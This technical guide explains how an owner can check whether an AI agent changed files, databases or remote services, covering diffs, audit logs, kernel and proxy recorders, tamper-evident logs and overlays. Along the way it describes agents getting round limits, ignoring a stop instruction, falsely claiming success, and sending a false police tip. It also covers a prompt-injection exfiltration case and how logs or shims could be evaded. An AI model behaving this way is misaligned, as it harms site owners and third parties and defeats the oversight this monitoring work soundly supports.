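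$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : x.\text{pk} = x'.\text{pk} \land x \neq x'\}$$

Here $T$ is the set of rows in the table, and $A \setminus B$ means everything in $A$ that isn't in $B$. The *primary key*, pk, is a value that identifies a row, such as an order number. In the last line, $x$ is a row from before the run and $x'$ is a row from after it.

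Suppose the shop's order table has five rows, and the agent's run leaves it like this:

| Order | Before: item, status, updated | After: item, status, updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mug, paid, 09:00 | mug, paid, 09:00 |
| 2 | lamp, paid, 09:05 | lamp, refunded, 10:02 |
| 3 | rug, open, 09:10 | rug, open, 10:03 |
| 4 | desk, open, 09:12 | (no row) |
| 5 | vase, paid, 09:20 | vase, paid, 09:20 |
| 6 | (no row) | test, paid, 10:04 |

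Read literally, the equations count an edited row three times. The new version of order 2 isn't in the old table, so it belongs to $\Delta_{\text{add}}$. The old version isn't in the new table, so it belongs to $\Delta_{\text{del}}$, and the pair belongs to $\Delta_{\text{mod}}$. To get the usual meaning, the checker compares the keys before comparing the values:

| | Literal equations | After matching keys |
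|---|---|---|
| Added | 2, 3, 6 | 6 |
| Deleted | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Modified | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

The difference matters because Agent-Diff fails a run for any change that is neither required nor confined to ignored fields. If the task were to refund order 2, the literal equations would produce an extra, unexpected insertion and deletion, so a correct refund would fail. The rule works only if the comparison matches rows by key.

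For an inspection, the list of required changes is empty. Order 3 passes because only its `updated` timestamp changed, and that field is on the ignore list. Any one of orders 2, 4 and 6 is enough to fail the run.

The checker can do this comparison in SQL, but should use `IS DISTINCT FROM`, which treats a null (a missing value) as an ordinary value. Comparing a null with anything using `<>` gives neither true nor false, so a query for rows where `old.note <> new.note` will miss a note that the agent added to an order without one.

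### How Agent-Diff uses the comparison

The benchmark has 224 tasks across four services: Box (files), Slack (messages), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. A task needs between 1 and 24 requests to the service, 5.3 on average. Pysklo and colleagues had language models draft the tasks and people check them. In each run, a single agent has sole access to a fresh copy of the same data, so every difference comes from that agent and no control run is necessary.

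Each task requires one or more changes. The scoring gives an agent credit for each required change it makes, but a single unexplained change reduces its credit for that task to zero. For example, if an agent makes all four changes required by one task but also deletes an unrelated file, and then completes a second task that requires one change, its score is $(0 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 20\%$. Its pass rate, the share of tasks completed without fault, is 50%.

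The benchmark tested nine models. Without documentation for the services, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best, with a score of 88.1 and a pass rate of 76%, and Llama-4-Scout did worst, with 38.0 and 29%. These figures count unfinished work and unwanted changes together, so they don't show how often an agent altered something it should have left alone. Every task also requires some change, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can inspect a service without changing it.

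In one of the published examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to add files to a Box "hub", a type of shared collection, without documentation. It guessed the wrong part of the interface, sent requests to modify files there, got empty replies and then claimed success. With the documentation, it used the right requests and completed the task. An agent that is only supposed to look may likewise send a write request to an unfamiliar service to find out what it does, which is another reason to supply documentation and a read-only credential.

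The agents in Agent-Diff used replicas of the four services. Pysklo and colleagues describe a service as a function $f(r, S) \to (S', O)$, which takes a request $r$ and a state $S$ and produces a new state $S'$ and an output $O$. They aimed for replicas that behave the same as the originals for every request the tasks use. To check this, they sent the same requests to both and compared the structure of the replies, such as field names, types and error codes.

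The replicas leave out notifications, analytics and caching because the agent can't see them and they don't affect the score. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes some of the effects a no-change check is meant to detect. Adding someone to an event on the real Google Calendar can send an email, while in the replica it only adds a row. If the agent then deletes the row, the state diff can be empty even though the same actions on the real service could have sent a guest an invitation.

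*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same scoring as τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. It explains that a run succeeds if the final state is equivalent to the one that a correct series of tool calls would produce. If the agent also deleted an unrelated booking, the two states would differ and the run would fail. This doesn't fit well with what Pysklo and colleagues write when they contrast their method with τ-bench's, which is that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed anything unrelated.

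τ-bench and Agent-Diff differ mainly in how they define success. τ-bench has one target state for each task, whereas Agent-Diff has a list of conditions that several final states could satisfy, so it needs a separate rule against unexpected changes. For an inspection, the two approaches are equivalent because the target state is the starting state. Both miss changes that are undone before the final check.

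### Cheaper signals of change

Copying every table is slow for a large database. The checker can instead have PostgreSQL compute a hash of each table's rows, in a fixed order:

```
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ READ ONLY;
SELECT count(*),
       sha256(convert_to(string_agg(o::text, E'\n' ORDER BY id), 'UTF8'))
FROM orders o;
COMMIT;
```

The query turns each row into text, joins the rows in order of their `id` and hashes the result. With the isolation level `REPEATABLE READ`, every query in the transaction reads the database as it was at the first query. The owner can therefore hash all the tables one after another and get a consistent snapshot even if customers keep ordering, which isn't possible with live files. PostgreSQL also lets one transaction export its snapshot to others, so several connections can share the work on a large database.

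The text of a row depends on session settings such as the time zone, so both runs need the same settings. For a very large table, the owner can hash ranges of rows separately, which also helps locate any change.

A checker can miss changes if its role can't read every row. PostgreSQL's built-in `pg_read_all_data` role can read all tables, but according to PostgreSQL's documentation, it doesn't bypass *row-level security*, rules that hide some rows from some users. If a rule hides wholesale orders from the checker, the hashes will match even if the agent deleted all of them. The owner can give the checker's role the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, or set `row_security` to `off` so that PostgreSQL reports an error instead of leaving rows out.

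Row hashes also don't cover sequences. Suppose the agent checks whether an insert would work by inserting a test order inside a transaction and then rolling it back. The row disappears, but PostgreSQL doesn't return the order number to the sequence, so the next customer's order skips a number. An owner who cares about gaps in the numbering should record the sequences separately.

PostgreSQL keeps other records that can reveal a change even if the values are the same afterwards. Each row has a hidden `xmin` column, which holds the ID of the transaction that wrote the row's current version. If the agent sets order 1 to "open" and then back to "paid", the row has its old values but a new `xmin`. A deleted row has no `xmin` to compare, so the checker also needs the list of keys from before the run.

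PostgreSQL normally assigns an identifier only to a transaction that writes, so if the database's transaction counter hasn't moved, no ordinary write to a table took place. The owner can check the counter without moving it by calling `pg_current_snapshot()`. Calling `pg_current_xact_id()` moves the counter if the current transaction doesn't already have an identifier, because the function assigns one.

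The position in the write-ahead log moves with every logged write, so if it's the same before and after the run, that's strong evidence that no logged change happened. If it has moved, the data may still be unchanged. PostgreSQL also adds log entries during routine maintenance, and with some settings even a read-only query can add them, because PostgreSQL tidies the pages it reads. The position will nearly always have moved on a live server, so this check is mainly useful on a quiet copy.

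Kubernetes gives each object a *resource version*, which changes each time the server stores a change to the object. If an agent edits a setting and then restores it, the resource version still ends up different from the original. The resource version also changes when Kubernetes updates an object's status, for example because a container restarted, so a difference doesn't prove that someone edited the configuration. For many types of object, Kubernetes also keeps a *generation* number, which goes up only when the requested configuration changes. If the agent deleted an object and created it again, the new object has a different unique identifier.

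| Signal | Reveals a change that the agent undid? | Main cause of false alarms | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row hashes | No | Other users' writes | Hidden rows, sequences, permissions |
| `xmin` of each row | Yes, if it edited an existing row | Other users' writes | Rows it added and deleted again |
| Transaction counter | Yes | Maintenance and other users | Doesn't show what changed |
| Write-ahead log position | Yes | Maintenance, and sometimes reads | Doesn't show what changed without further analysis |
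| Kubernetes resource version | Yes, for objects the checker recorded | Status updates | Objects created and deleted in between |

For the shop, the row hashes and `xmin` values together are a sensible minimum. Collecting them takes one pass over each table, and they show which rows to look at. The transaction counter and log position are quick to read, so the owner can record them anyway, in case they haven't changed.

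### Cloud audit logs

A cloud account may have no table to hash, but the provider usually keeps an *audit log* that records the time of each request and the identity that made it. Unlike a state diff, the log can separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. This requires the agent to have its own identity, because the log will attribute any request made with the owner's key to the owner.

CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, marks each event as read-only or not, so the owner can list the writes made by the agent's identity. AWS decides which requests count as read-only, so this list may omit some changes, such as the agent receiving a message from a queue.

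An empty list can mean that the log doesn't cover the relevant type of request. By default, AWS CloudTrail records *management events*, such as deleting a storage volume, but not *data events*, such as deleting one file from cloud storage. Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but for most services the owner has to switch on the Data Access logs, which cover changes to users' stored data.

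CloudTrail also delivers events to the log late, about five minutes after the request on average, and AWS doesn't guarantee that figure. If the owner checks one minute after the agent stops, the log may lack the last few requests. The owner can make a recognisable request after the run and wait for it to appear, which helps a little because it shows that the log is working. But CloudTrail doesn't deliver events in order, so earlier requests could still be missing when this one appears.

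### When the answer is "unknown"

The same problem affects direct reads of a service. Many services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, which is called *eventual consistency*, so a read just after a write may return the old value. Suppose the agent's last action changes a setting at the payment company, and the owner immediately compares the settings with the baseline. If the read returns the old value, the settings will match and the owner will record that nothing changed, even though the new setting appears a minute later.

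Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, studied a closely related problem. When a request times out, the agent gets an error even though the service may have carried out the request. If the agent tries again, it may send a customer the same message twice. Their remedy is a *verifier*, a read-only check of whether the intended change has happened, and the agent tries again only if it hasn't. The verifier can return true, false or unknown, because a read can be inconclusive when updates are delayed.

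They tested this in a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice, and ran 300 sessions with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest fault level, 35% of requests timed out after reaching the service and 25% of updates appeared late. Each percentage in this table comes from 25 runs at that level:

| Task | Method | Task succeeded | Duplicate action occurred |
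|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Retry without checking | 64% | 72% |
| Activate a customer | Check before retrying | 100% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Retry without checking | 96% | 76% |
| Record an invoice | Check before retrying | 100% | 20% |

The invoice task is the most relevant to a no-change check. When the agent retried without checking, the final state was correct in 96% of runs, but 76% included a duplicate action. A check of the required final state would have missed nearly all of the duplicates.

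The evidence is limited. Mansoor and colleagues chose the fault rates and wrote the verifiers by hand for two tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to real services. They also describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but the p-values for the customer task at the low and medium fault levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying had a slightly higher success rate than checking and then retrying, about 80% against 72%.

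The paper is also inconsistent about the third answer, "unknown". Its method section defines it, but its discussion of future work describes the decisions as binary. The published algorithm checks again after an unknown result and returns "failure" when the attempts run out. The experiments allowed only one retry, so on a literal reading a single inconclusive check would count as a failed request. That may be acceptable for an agent trying to finish a task, but a no-change check can't treat "unknown" this way, because a failed request would suggest that nothing changed.

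The checker should keep the three answers apart:

| What the checker finds | Answer |
|---|---|
| A difference that the agent caused and the list of expected differences doesn't cover | Changed |
| No such difference, after a long enough wait, and every request by the agent has a known result | No change found |
| No such difference yet, but the wait isn't over, part of the log is missing, or a request has no known result | Unknown |

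A new value settles the question as soon as it appears, provided that the checker can trace it to the agent. An old value might only mean that the update hasn't arrived, so "no change found" always needs a wait. For the payment account, the owner could proceed as follows:

1. Withdraw the agent's credential as soon as it stops, so that it can't send anything further. Requests that the service has already accepted may still take effect.
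2. Search the session record for write requests that timed out or returned an unclear error.
3. Look up the result of each one, if the service provides a way to do so, such as an operation number.
4. Compare the settings with the baseline, and again after the longest delay the provider documents.
5. Record "unknown" if a request still has no known result or the provider gives no limit on the delay.

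Before checking a PostgreSQL replica, the owner notes the position of the main server's write-ahead log after the agent stops, and waits until the replica has applied everything up to that position. The replica then includes every change the agent committed on the main server. Most remote services offer no comparable way to tell when all changes have appeared. If the provider doesn't document how long updates take to appear, the owner can change a harmless test setting several times and time each change, but a later update could take longer than any of them.

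## Recording what happens between two snapshots

A late update shows up if the checker waits long enough and compares again, but a comparison misses any change that is fully undone before the second snapshot. Suppose the web shop's agent tests what happens when `config.yaml` is missing. It copies the file to a temporary directory, deletes the original, runs a few tests for 40 seconds and copies the file back with `cp -p`, which keeps its permissions and modification time. The two manifests match, although a customer who tried to pay during those 40 seconds may have got an error.

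The agent then uses a contact form on the payment company's website to ask about the new library, and the company's support system creates a ticket. The owner's files and payment account settings stay the same, and the owner can't list the payment company's tickets before or after the run.

The missing file was a transient change and the ticket is an external effect, so a state diff can't reveal either. To find them, the checker needs a list of the agent's operations.

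Taking snapshots more often doesn't help much. If a change lasts $d$ seconds and starts at a random moment, snapshots every $T$ seconds catch it with probability $d/T$ when $d < T$. With a snapshot every ten minutes, the owner has a $40/600$ chance, about 7%, of noticing that `config.yaml` was missing for 40 seconds. Change times or a filesystem's own list of modified files may indicate that something happened to the file, but they don't identify the program responsible. Snapshots of the shop also won't show the support ticket, however often the owner takes them.

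### Where to record

The checker can record the agent's actions at several points, from inside the agent program out to the network.

| Recording point | What it covers | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The model's requests, with their arguments and results | What a command did once it started | Very little, since many agent programs already keep one |
| Wrapper around shell commands | The commands it wraps, with their arguments | Built-in file tools, and anything a script does itself | A small program for each command |
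| System calls or kernel events | File, process and network operations on the machine | Processes it doesn't follow, and effects on other machines | From under 1% to several times the normal running time |
| Network proxy | Requests that leave through it | Local changes, and the contents of requests it can't decrypt | Setting it up, and protecting any secrets it records |

A *tool-call log* is the agent program's record of what the model requested and what came back. It records edits made with built-in tools precisely, because the agent program carries out those edits itself. For a shell command, it records only the command's text and output. If the entry is `python check.py`, the owner knows that the agent asked to run a script but not which files the script touched.

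In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) separate what an agent's software reports from what the machine records. A logged request to run a command doesn't prove that the command ran, and a tool may start further processes that never appear in the log. They argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted gap. Their system can link a command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate. In their tests, this rule still produced false links when the true process was missing from the record, because a wrong process could be the only candidate.

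The log also needs each request's arguments. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a current draft standard for agent authorization requires logging the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The owner couldn't tell from an entry like "edit file", with no path, whether the edit was inside the boundary.

### The two-channel recorder

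Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built a recorder for a benchmark of agents that do more than a harmless request calls for. It starts with a *shim*, a small program that takes the place of an ordinary command:

1. When someone types `rm`, the shell looks for a program of that name in a list of directories called `PATH`.
2. The recorder puts its own directory at the front of the list, with a substitute `rm` in it.
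3. The shell finds the substitute, which records the call. The record has the time, the run, the command and its arguments, the working directory, the type of action and a severity.

The shim covers 31 commands, including `rm`, `mv`, `chmod`, `git` and `curl`. But coding agents usually have built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, and these don't go through the shell. If Claude Code changes `config.yaml` with its Edit tool, the agent program writes the file itself without looking up a command in `PATH`, so the shim doesn't record the change.

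Qu and colleagues therefore added a second channel, the stream of events that each agent product publishes about its own tool calls. An adapter of about 100 lines of Python converts each product's events into the same format as the shim's records. The recorder also hashes the files before and after the run and keeps a full copy of the final directory, so the checker can apply a new rule without rerunning the agent. This would help an owner who realised after the run that the boundary was too narrow.

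Some changes could still escape both channels and the snapshots. Suppose the agent runs a Python script that deletes `config.yaml`, tests something and writes the file back. The event stream contains the command that started the script, but not the deletion. Python deletes the file with its own function, so the shim's `rm` never runs, and the hashes match at the end. A command called by its full path, such as `/bin/rm`, also bypasses the shim, as does a redirect such as `> config.yaml`, which the shell carries out itself.

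Qu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for changes made elsewhere, for example through a remote service that their network logger doesn't capture. Their remedy is to list, before a scenario enters the benchmark, every place the agent could write to. They require complete coverage, yet their statement of limitations excludes actions that don't pass through the shim. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a second channel meant to cover such actions.

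### System calls and kernel events

A Python script, `/bin/rm` and the Edit tool must all use a *system call*, a request to the kernel, to delete or change a file. Recording system calls therefore covers all three.

On Linux, `strace` can record the system calls made by a command and, with the `-f` option, by every process it starts. It normally pauses the process before and after each call, which can greatly slow a job that handles many files. A faster method is *eBPF*, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks that each program is safe, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file.

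*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses eBPF to record an agent's file and network activity along with its conversation with the model. The tool links the two by tracking which process started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matching file names or commands in the reply with those in the system calls. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server during a software build. The tool captured the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file. Comparing files before and after would have missed the theft, because reading and sending a file doesn't change its contents.

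Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later measured AgentSight again alongside a recorder of their own. The table shows how much longer three jobs took with each tool running:

| Job for the agent | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
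| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues claim an overhead below 3%. Their average is 2.9%, but only one of the three jobs was below 3%. Each figure is based on three runs in the 2025 paper and five in the 2026 paper, and an agent doesn't take exactly the same steps each time. In one comparison, Bao and colleagues measured a slightly shorter time with a reduced version of their recorder than with no recorder, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, every figure is low enough that an owner could leave either tool running for a whole inspection.

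Other collectors slow programs down far more. Wong and Chen also built a portable one for Windows, macOS and Linux. On three fixed workloads under Linux, it increased the median running time by 62.3% to 408.8%. At the top of that range, a ten-second job takes about 51 seconds. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because an agent's session includes a lot of waiting for the model, which hides some of the slowdown from recording.

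The portable collector also works by *sampling*. It checks the running processes at intervals, so, like repeated snapshots, it can miss a process that starts and ends between checks. If a collector checked every 250 milliseconds and an `rm` command took 5 milliseconds, the chance of catching it would be $5/250$, or 2%. An inspection that depends on detecting one short command needs a recorder triggered by the event itself.

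### Writes by processes the agent didn't start

To limit the volume of data, AgentSight records only the agent's processes and their descendants. If the agent sends a test order to the running shop, AgentSight can record the connection but not the resulting write to `orders.db`, because that write comes from the server, which the agent didn't start.

Bao and colleagues give a more serious example. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it with `cron`, the system service that starts jobs at set times. An hour later, after the agent has exited, `cron` runs the script, which opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. A recorder that follows only the agent's descendant processes misses this, because `cron` started the script.

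AgentLoupe deals with this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model and passing it on:

1. A process that acts on the model's reply gets the label, and so do the processes it starts.
2. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label.
3. When another process later opens that file, it gets the label too, even if `cron` started it.
4. Network connections carry the label in the same way.

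In the `cron` test, this connected the attacker's session to the exchange that had produced the script. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a similar method for following effects through files. But labels can spread too far, since a widely read file could pass its label to processes that have little to do with the agent. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe mislabels something or misses a real connection, and their evidence comes from two case studies.

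For a no-change check, it's often simpler to select events by path than by process. Linux's audit system can do this with one rule:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F dir=/srv/shop -F perm=wa -k shop
```

This records attempts by any process to open a file below `/srv/shop` for writing, to create, delete or rename one, or to change its permissions or owner. Each entry includes the program and the user, so the agent's entries are easy to pick out if it has its own account. If nothing else should be writing there, an empty record is good evidence that neither the agent nor another process, such as `cron` or the server, wrote anything.

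That evidence has some gaps. The rule records when a process opens a file, not each write, so a server that opened `orders.db` before the run can keep writing to it without a new entry. The rule also doesn't cover file operations that a program queues through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface. Those operations need a separate rule. A busy system can also lose events. `auditctl -s` prints the number lost, and if that number rises during the run, the owner can't treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

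### A network proxy

Kernel events can show that a process connected to the payment company's server, but not whether it read a page or created a ticket. The checker needs the request itself to find that out. A *proxy*, a program that passes requests between the agent's machine and the internet, can log each one.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy records only the host, the time and the amount of data. To record the method, full address and contents, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires the owner to install the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine. Some programs reject this certificate. The log will then contain any passwords and keys in the requests, so the owner has to store it carefully. The owner also has to block direct connections with a firewall, because requests that bypass the proxy won't be in the log.

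AgentSight and AgentLoupe do not need the certificate because they read data as it enters or leaves the encryption library on the machine. This works only for programs that use a library the recorder is attached to, and Bao and colleagues note that different agent products need different attachment points.

Zhao describes a made-up law case that shows what a separate network record adds. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent keeps a log, and so does the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The gateway records the recipient and computes the hash of each attachment itself. An auditor can then compare the two logs. An email in only the gateway's log means that the agent's log is incomplete, while one in only the agent's log may never have been delivered.

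The web shop's owner can compare records the same way. Every write in the kernel record should be traceable to a logged tool call, and every edit in the tool-call log should have a matching kernel event. A mismatch shows that at least one recorder missed something or that another program was involved. The comparison won't reveal anything that both recorders missed.

### Reading one trace

Suppose the boundary is the shop's directory, and the owner has a tool-call log, kernel events for every process and a proxy that decrypts what it can. The owner needs a few rules for marking the events. A failed call changed nothing but is worth keeping as a sign of what the agent tried. Opening a file for reading counts as a read. Deleting or renaming a file or changing its permissions counts as a write. Opening a file for writing counts as a write if the call created or emptied the file. Otherwise, it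 is undetermined until the record shows data going into the file.

| Time | Recorded by | Event | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Tool-call log | A built-in tool reads `config.yaml` | Read |
| 10:00:09 | Kernel | `git status` replaces `.git/index` | Write inside |
| 10:00:31 | Kernel | `cp` creates `/tmp/config.bak` | Write outside |
| 10:00:32 | Kernel | `rm` deletes `config.yaml` | Write inside |
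| 10:01:12 | Kernel | `cp` creates `config.yaml` | Write inside |
| 10:01:50 | Proxy | A `GET` request fetches a page of public documentation | Read |
| 10:02:05 | Proxy | A `POST` request sends the contact form, and the reply contains a ticket number | Write outside |
| 10:02:30 | Proxy | A script sends 2,140 bytes to an unfamiliar host, which the proxy can't decrypt | Undetermined |
| 10:02:44 | Kernel | `curl` connects to the shop's own server | Undetermined |
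| 10:02:44 | Kernel | The server writes to `orders.db` | Write inside, cause undetermined |

Comparing file hashes after this run would show two differences, in `.git/index` and `orders.db`. The support ticket and the deletion of `config.yaml` appear only in the trace.

The connection from `curl` and the write to `orders.db` happened in the same second, but that doesn't prove that the connection caused the write. The server's access log should show whether it did. If the log contains an order from the same machine at 10:02:44, the agent caused the write. If `curl` only fetched the front page, the order probably came from a customer.

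Under Zhao's rule for claims that every action met a policy, one reliably recorded violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. The deletion at 10:00:32 is therefore enough to show that the agent changed the target. To support such a claim, the auditor also needs evidence that the records cover every relevant action. Suppose the owner had also included the unfamiliar host in the boundary, and the trace held only reads and the 2,140 encrypted bytes. The answer would then be "unknown", as it is for a remote request with no known result.

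### Keeping the records away from the agent

The owner has to keep the log, like the baseline, somewhere the agent can't write. Tool-call logs are often in the home directory of the user who runs the agent, so the agent's shell commands can usually edit them. Each entry should be copied out of the agent's reach as soon as it is written, since a copy made at the end of the run could already be missing entries. Some cloud storage can also lock a file against changes and deletion for a fixed period, even by the account that uploaded it.

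A *hash chain* makes later edits easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ means joining the data end to end. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions from a separate machine and builds its log this way. To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first mismatch or any gap in the numbering.

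With two-character stand-ins for the hashes, part of the shop's log might look like this:

```
1   read    config.yaml    previous 00    hash 4b
2   delete  config.yaml    previous 4b    hash e9
3   create  config.yaml    previous e9    hash 17
4   read    app.py         previous 17    hash c2
```

Verification fails if someone removes entries 2 and 3, because the numbering jumps from 1 to 4 and entry 4 refers to hash `17`, which is no longer there. It also fails if someone changes "delete" to "read" in entry 2, because that entry's hash is no longer `e9`.

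But this works only against someone who can't recompute the rest of the chain. The method is public and needs no secret, so anyone with write access to the whole log can produce a clean version:

```
1   read    config.yaml    previous 00    hash 4b
2   read    app.py         previous 4b    hash 8d
```

Every hash in this version is correct, so verification succeeds. A laptop can recompute a million short entries in seconds. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which uses a hash chain to record the decisions of a robot's control system, also notes that chaining alone doesn't prevent an attacker from deleting the log or replacing it with a new chain.

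What exposes the replacement is a copy of the last hash somewhere else. If the owner's colleague received `c2` at the end of the run, a log that ends in `8d` can't be the original. This outside copy is called an *anchor*, and it can take several forms:

- **A signature** made with a key that the agent can't use shows that the holder of the key approved this exact hash. If the key is on the agent's machine, the agent may be able to sign a false log too.
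- **A timestamp** from an outside service is a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. Nobody can then write a new log the following week and claim that it dates from the run.
- **A public append-only log** keeps the hash where anyone can look it up and nobody can quietly remove it.

An anchor protects only the entries before it. Suppose the owner's system sends the latest hash to the colleague every five minutes, at 10:00 and 10:05. If the agent deletes `config.yaml` at 10:00:32, it could rewrite the log at 10:03, and the 10:05 anchor would confirm the false version. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. Sending each entry to another machine as soon as it is written leaves even less time for a rewrite.

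How much of this the owner needs depends on who has to believe the result. An owner who only wants to know whether the agent changed something can trust a log on a second machine that the agent can't reach. A customer or an auditor may also want to know that the owner didn't edit the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the operator still requires others to trust the operator, which is the reason for an outside timestamp.

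None of these methods adds an event that the recorder missed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with anchors on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does. If the shop's only recorder were a shim and a Python script deleted `config.yaml`, the signed and timestamped log would still be valid but would not include the deletion.

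### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Someone also has to read the record, even if it is complete and well protected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far minimal. Creating a short link looks like part of reading a page, but it writes a new record to someone else's server.

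One of the forms was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it wrote in the form that the sender remembered seeing someone near a street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms.

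Claude sent the tip on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips. CBS News doesn't report what led Anthropic to the tip. Anthropic had the session's transcript and interprets it as Claude making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

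Search Engine Journal describes another case, an evaluation in which the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A tool-call log might show only a click on a button, while a decrypting proxy would show that the click sent the form.

Searching old transcripts for such actions is difficult at Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found an incident from January among them.

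Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched, about 2% of the total. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The web shop's owner has only one session to check. The trace above has ten events, and a real one could have thousands, but most will be reads that a program can filter out. The owner can read the remaining writes and undetermined events the same day, before approving the plan. At that point it may still be possible to withdraw a support ticket or cancel a test order.

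## Inspecting a disposable copy and replaying the session

Giving the agent a disposable copy of the target can prevent many changes that the owner would otherwise have to repair, for example by cancelling a test order or withdrawing a support ticket. If the agent can't reach the original, it can edit, delete and test freely, and the owner can then inspect the copy to see what the agent changed.

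After a session on the original, the owner can also repeat the session in a copy and see whether anything changes. This is weaker evidence because the second run may differ from the first.

### Running the agent on an overlay

For a directory as small as the web shop's, a full copy made with `cp -a` is good enough. For a larger one, Linux offers an *overlay*, which presents two directories as if they were one and copies a file only when it has to. As Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, the overlay only reads from the *lower* directory and sends every write to the *upper* directory. The owner could set one up like this:

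```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/snap/shop,upperdir=/ov/upper,workdir=/ov/work /ov/merged
```

Here `/snap/shop` is a snapshot of the shop's directory. `/ov/upper` and `/ov/work` both start empty, and the overlay needs `/ov/work` for its own use. The agent works in `/ov/merged`, which at first looks exactly like the snapshot. In the container from the earlier example, the owner would mount `/ov/merged` at `/work` instead of the read-only directory, and keep the other three directories out of the container.

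When a program reads a file, the kernel looks in the upper directory first and then in the lower one. When a program opens a lower file for writing, the kernel first copies the file to the upper directory, a step called *copy-up*. A short session might go as follows:

| What the agent does | What the kernel does | What the upper directory then has |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `app.py` | Reads it from the lower directory | Nothing |
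| Switches on a debug setting in `config.yaml` | Copies the file up and changes the copy | `config.yaml` with the new setting |
| Puts the old line back | Changes the copy again | `config.yaml` with its original contents |
| Queries `orders.db` with a program that opens it for reading and writing | Copies the file up, although the program writes nothing | `orders.db` with its original contents |
| Deletes `payments/tax.py` | Creates `payments/` and puts a deletion marker in it | A marker called a *whiteout*, which hides the original file |

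`/snap/shop` is the same after the session as before, so the claim that the agent left the original unchanged is true, even though the agent deleted a file in the copy. The upper directory shows that the same session would have changed the original if it had run there.

Brown warns that the overlay's behaviour is undefined if the lower directory changes while the overlay is in use. The owner therefore can't use the live directory as the lower one, because the server keeps saving orders there.

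### Reading the upper directory

The upper directory is quick to list because it has only the files and directories that the overlay copied, created or marked as deleted. But an entry there doesn't always mean something changed. In the example, `config.yaml` and `orders.db` both have their original contents, because the agent edited and then restored `config.yaml` and never wrote to `orders.db`.

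Modification times can often distinguish the two cases. Copy-up keeps a file's modification time, so `orders.db` still has its old one, while `config.yaml` has a new one from the edit. If the agent had restored `config.yaml` from a backup with `cp -p`, that file would also have its old time, and the owner would need a record of system calls to tell the cases apart. The change time can't distinguish them, because both copies are new files.

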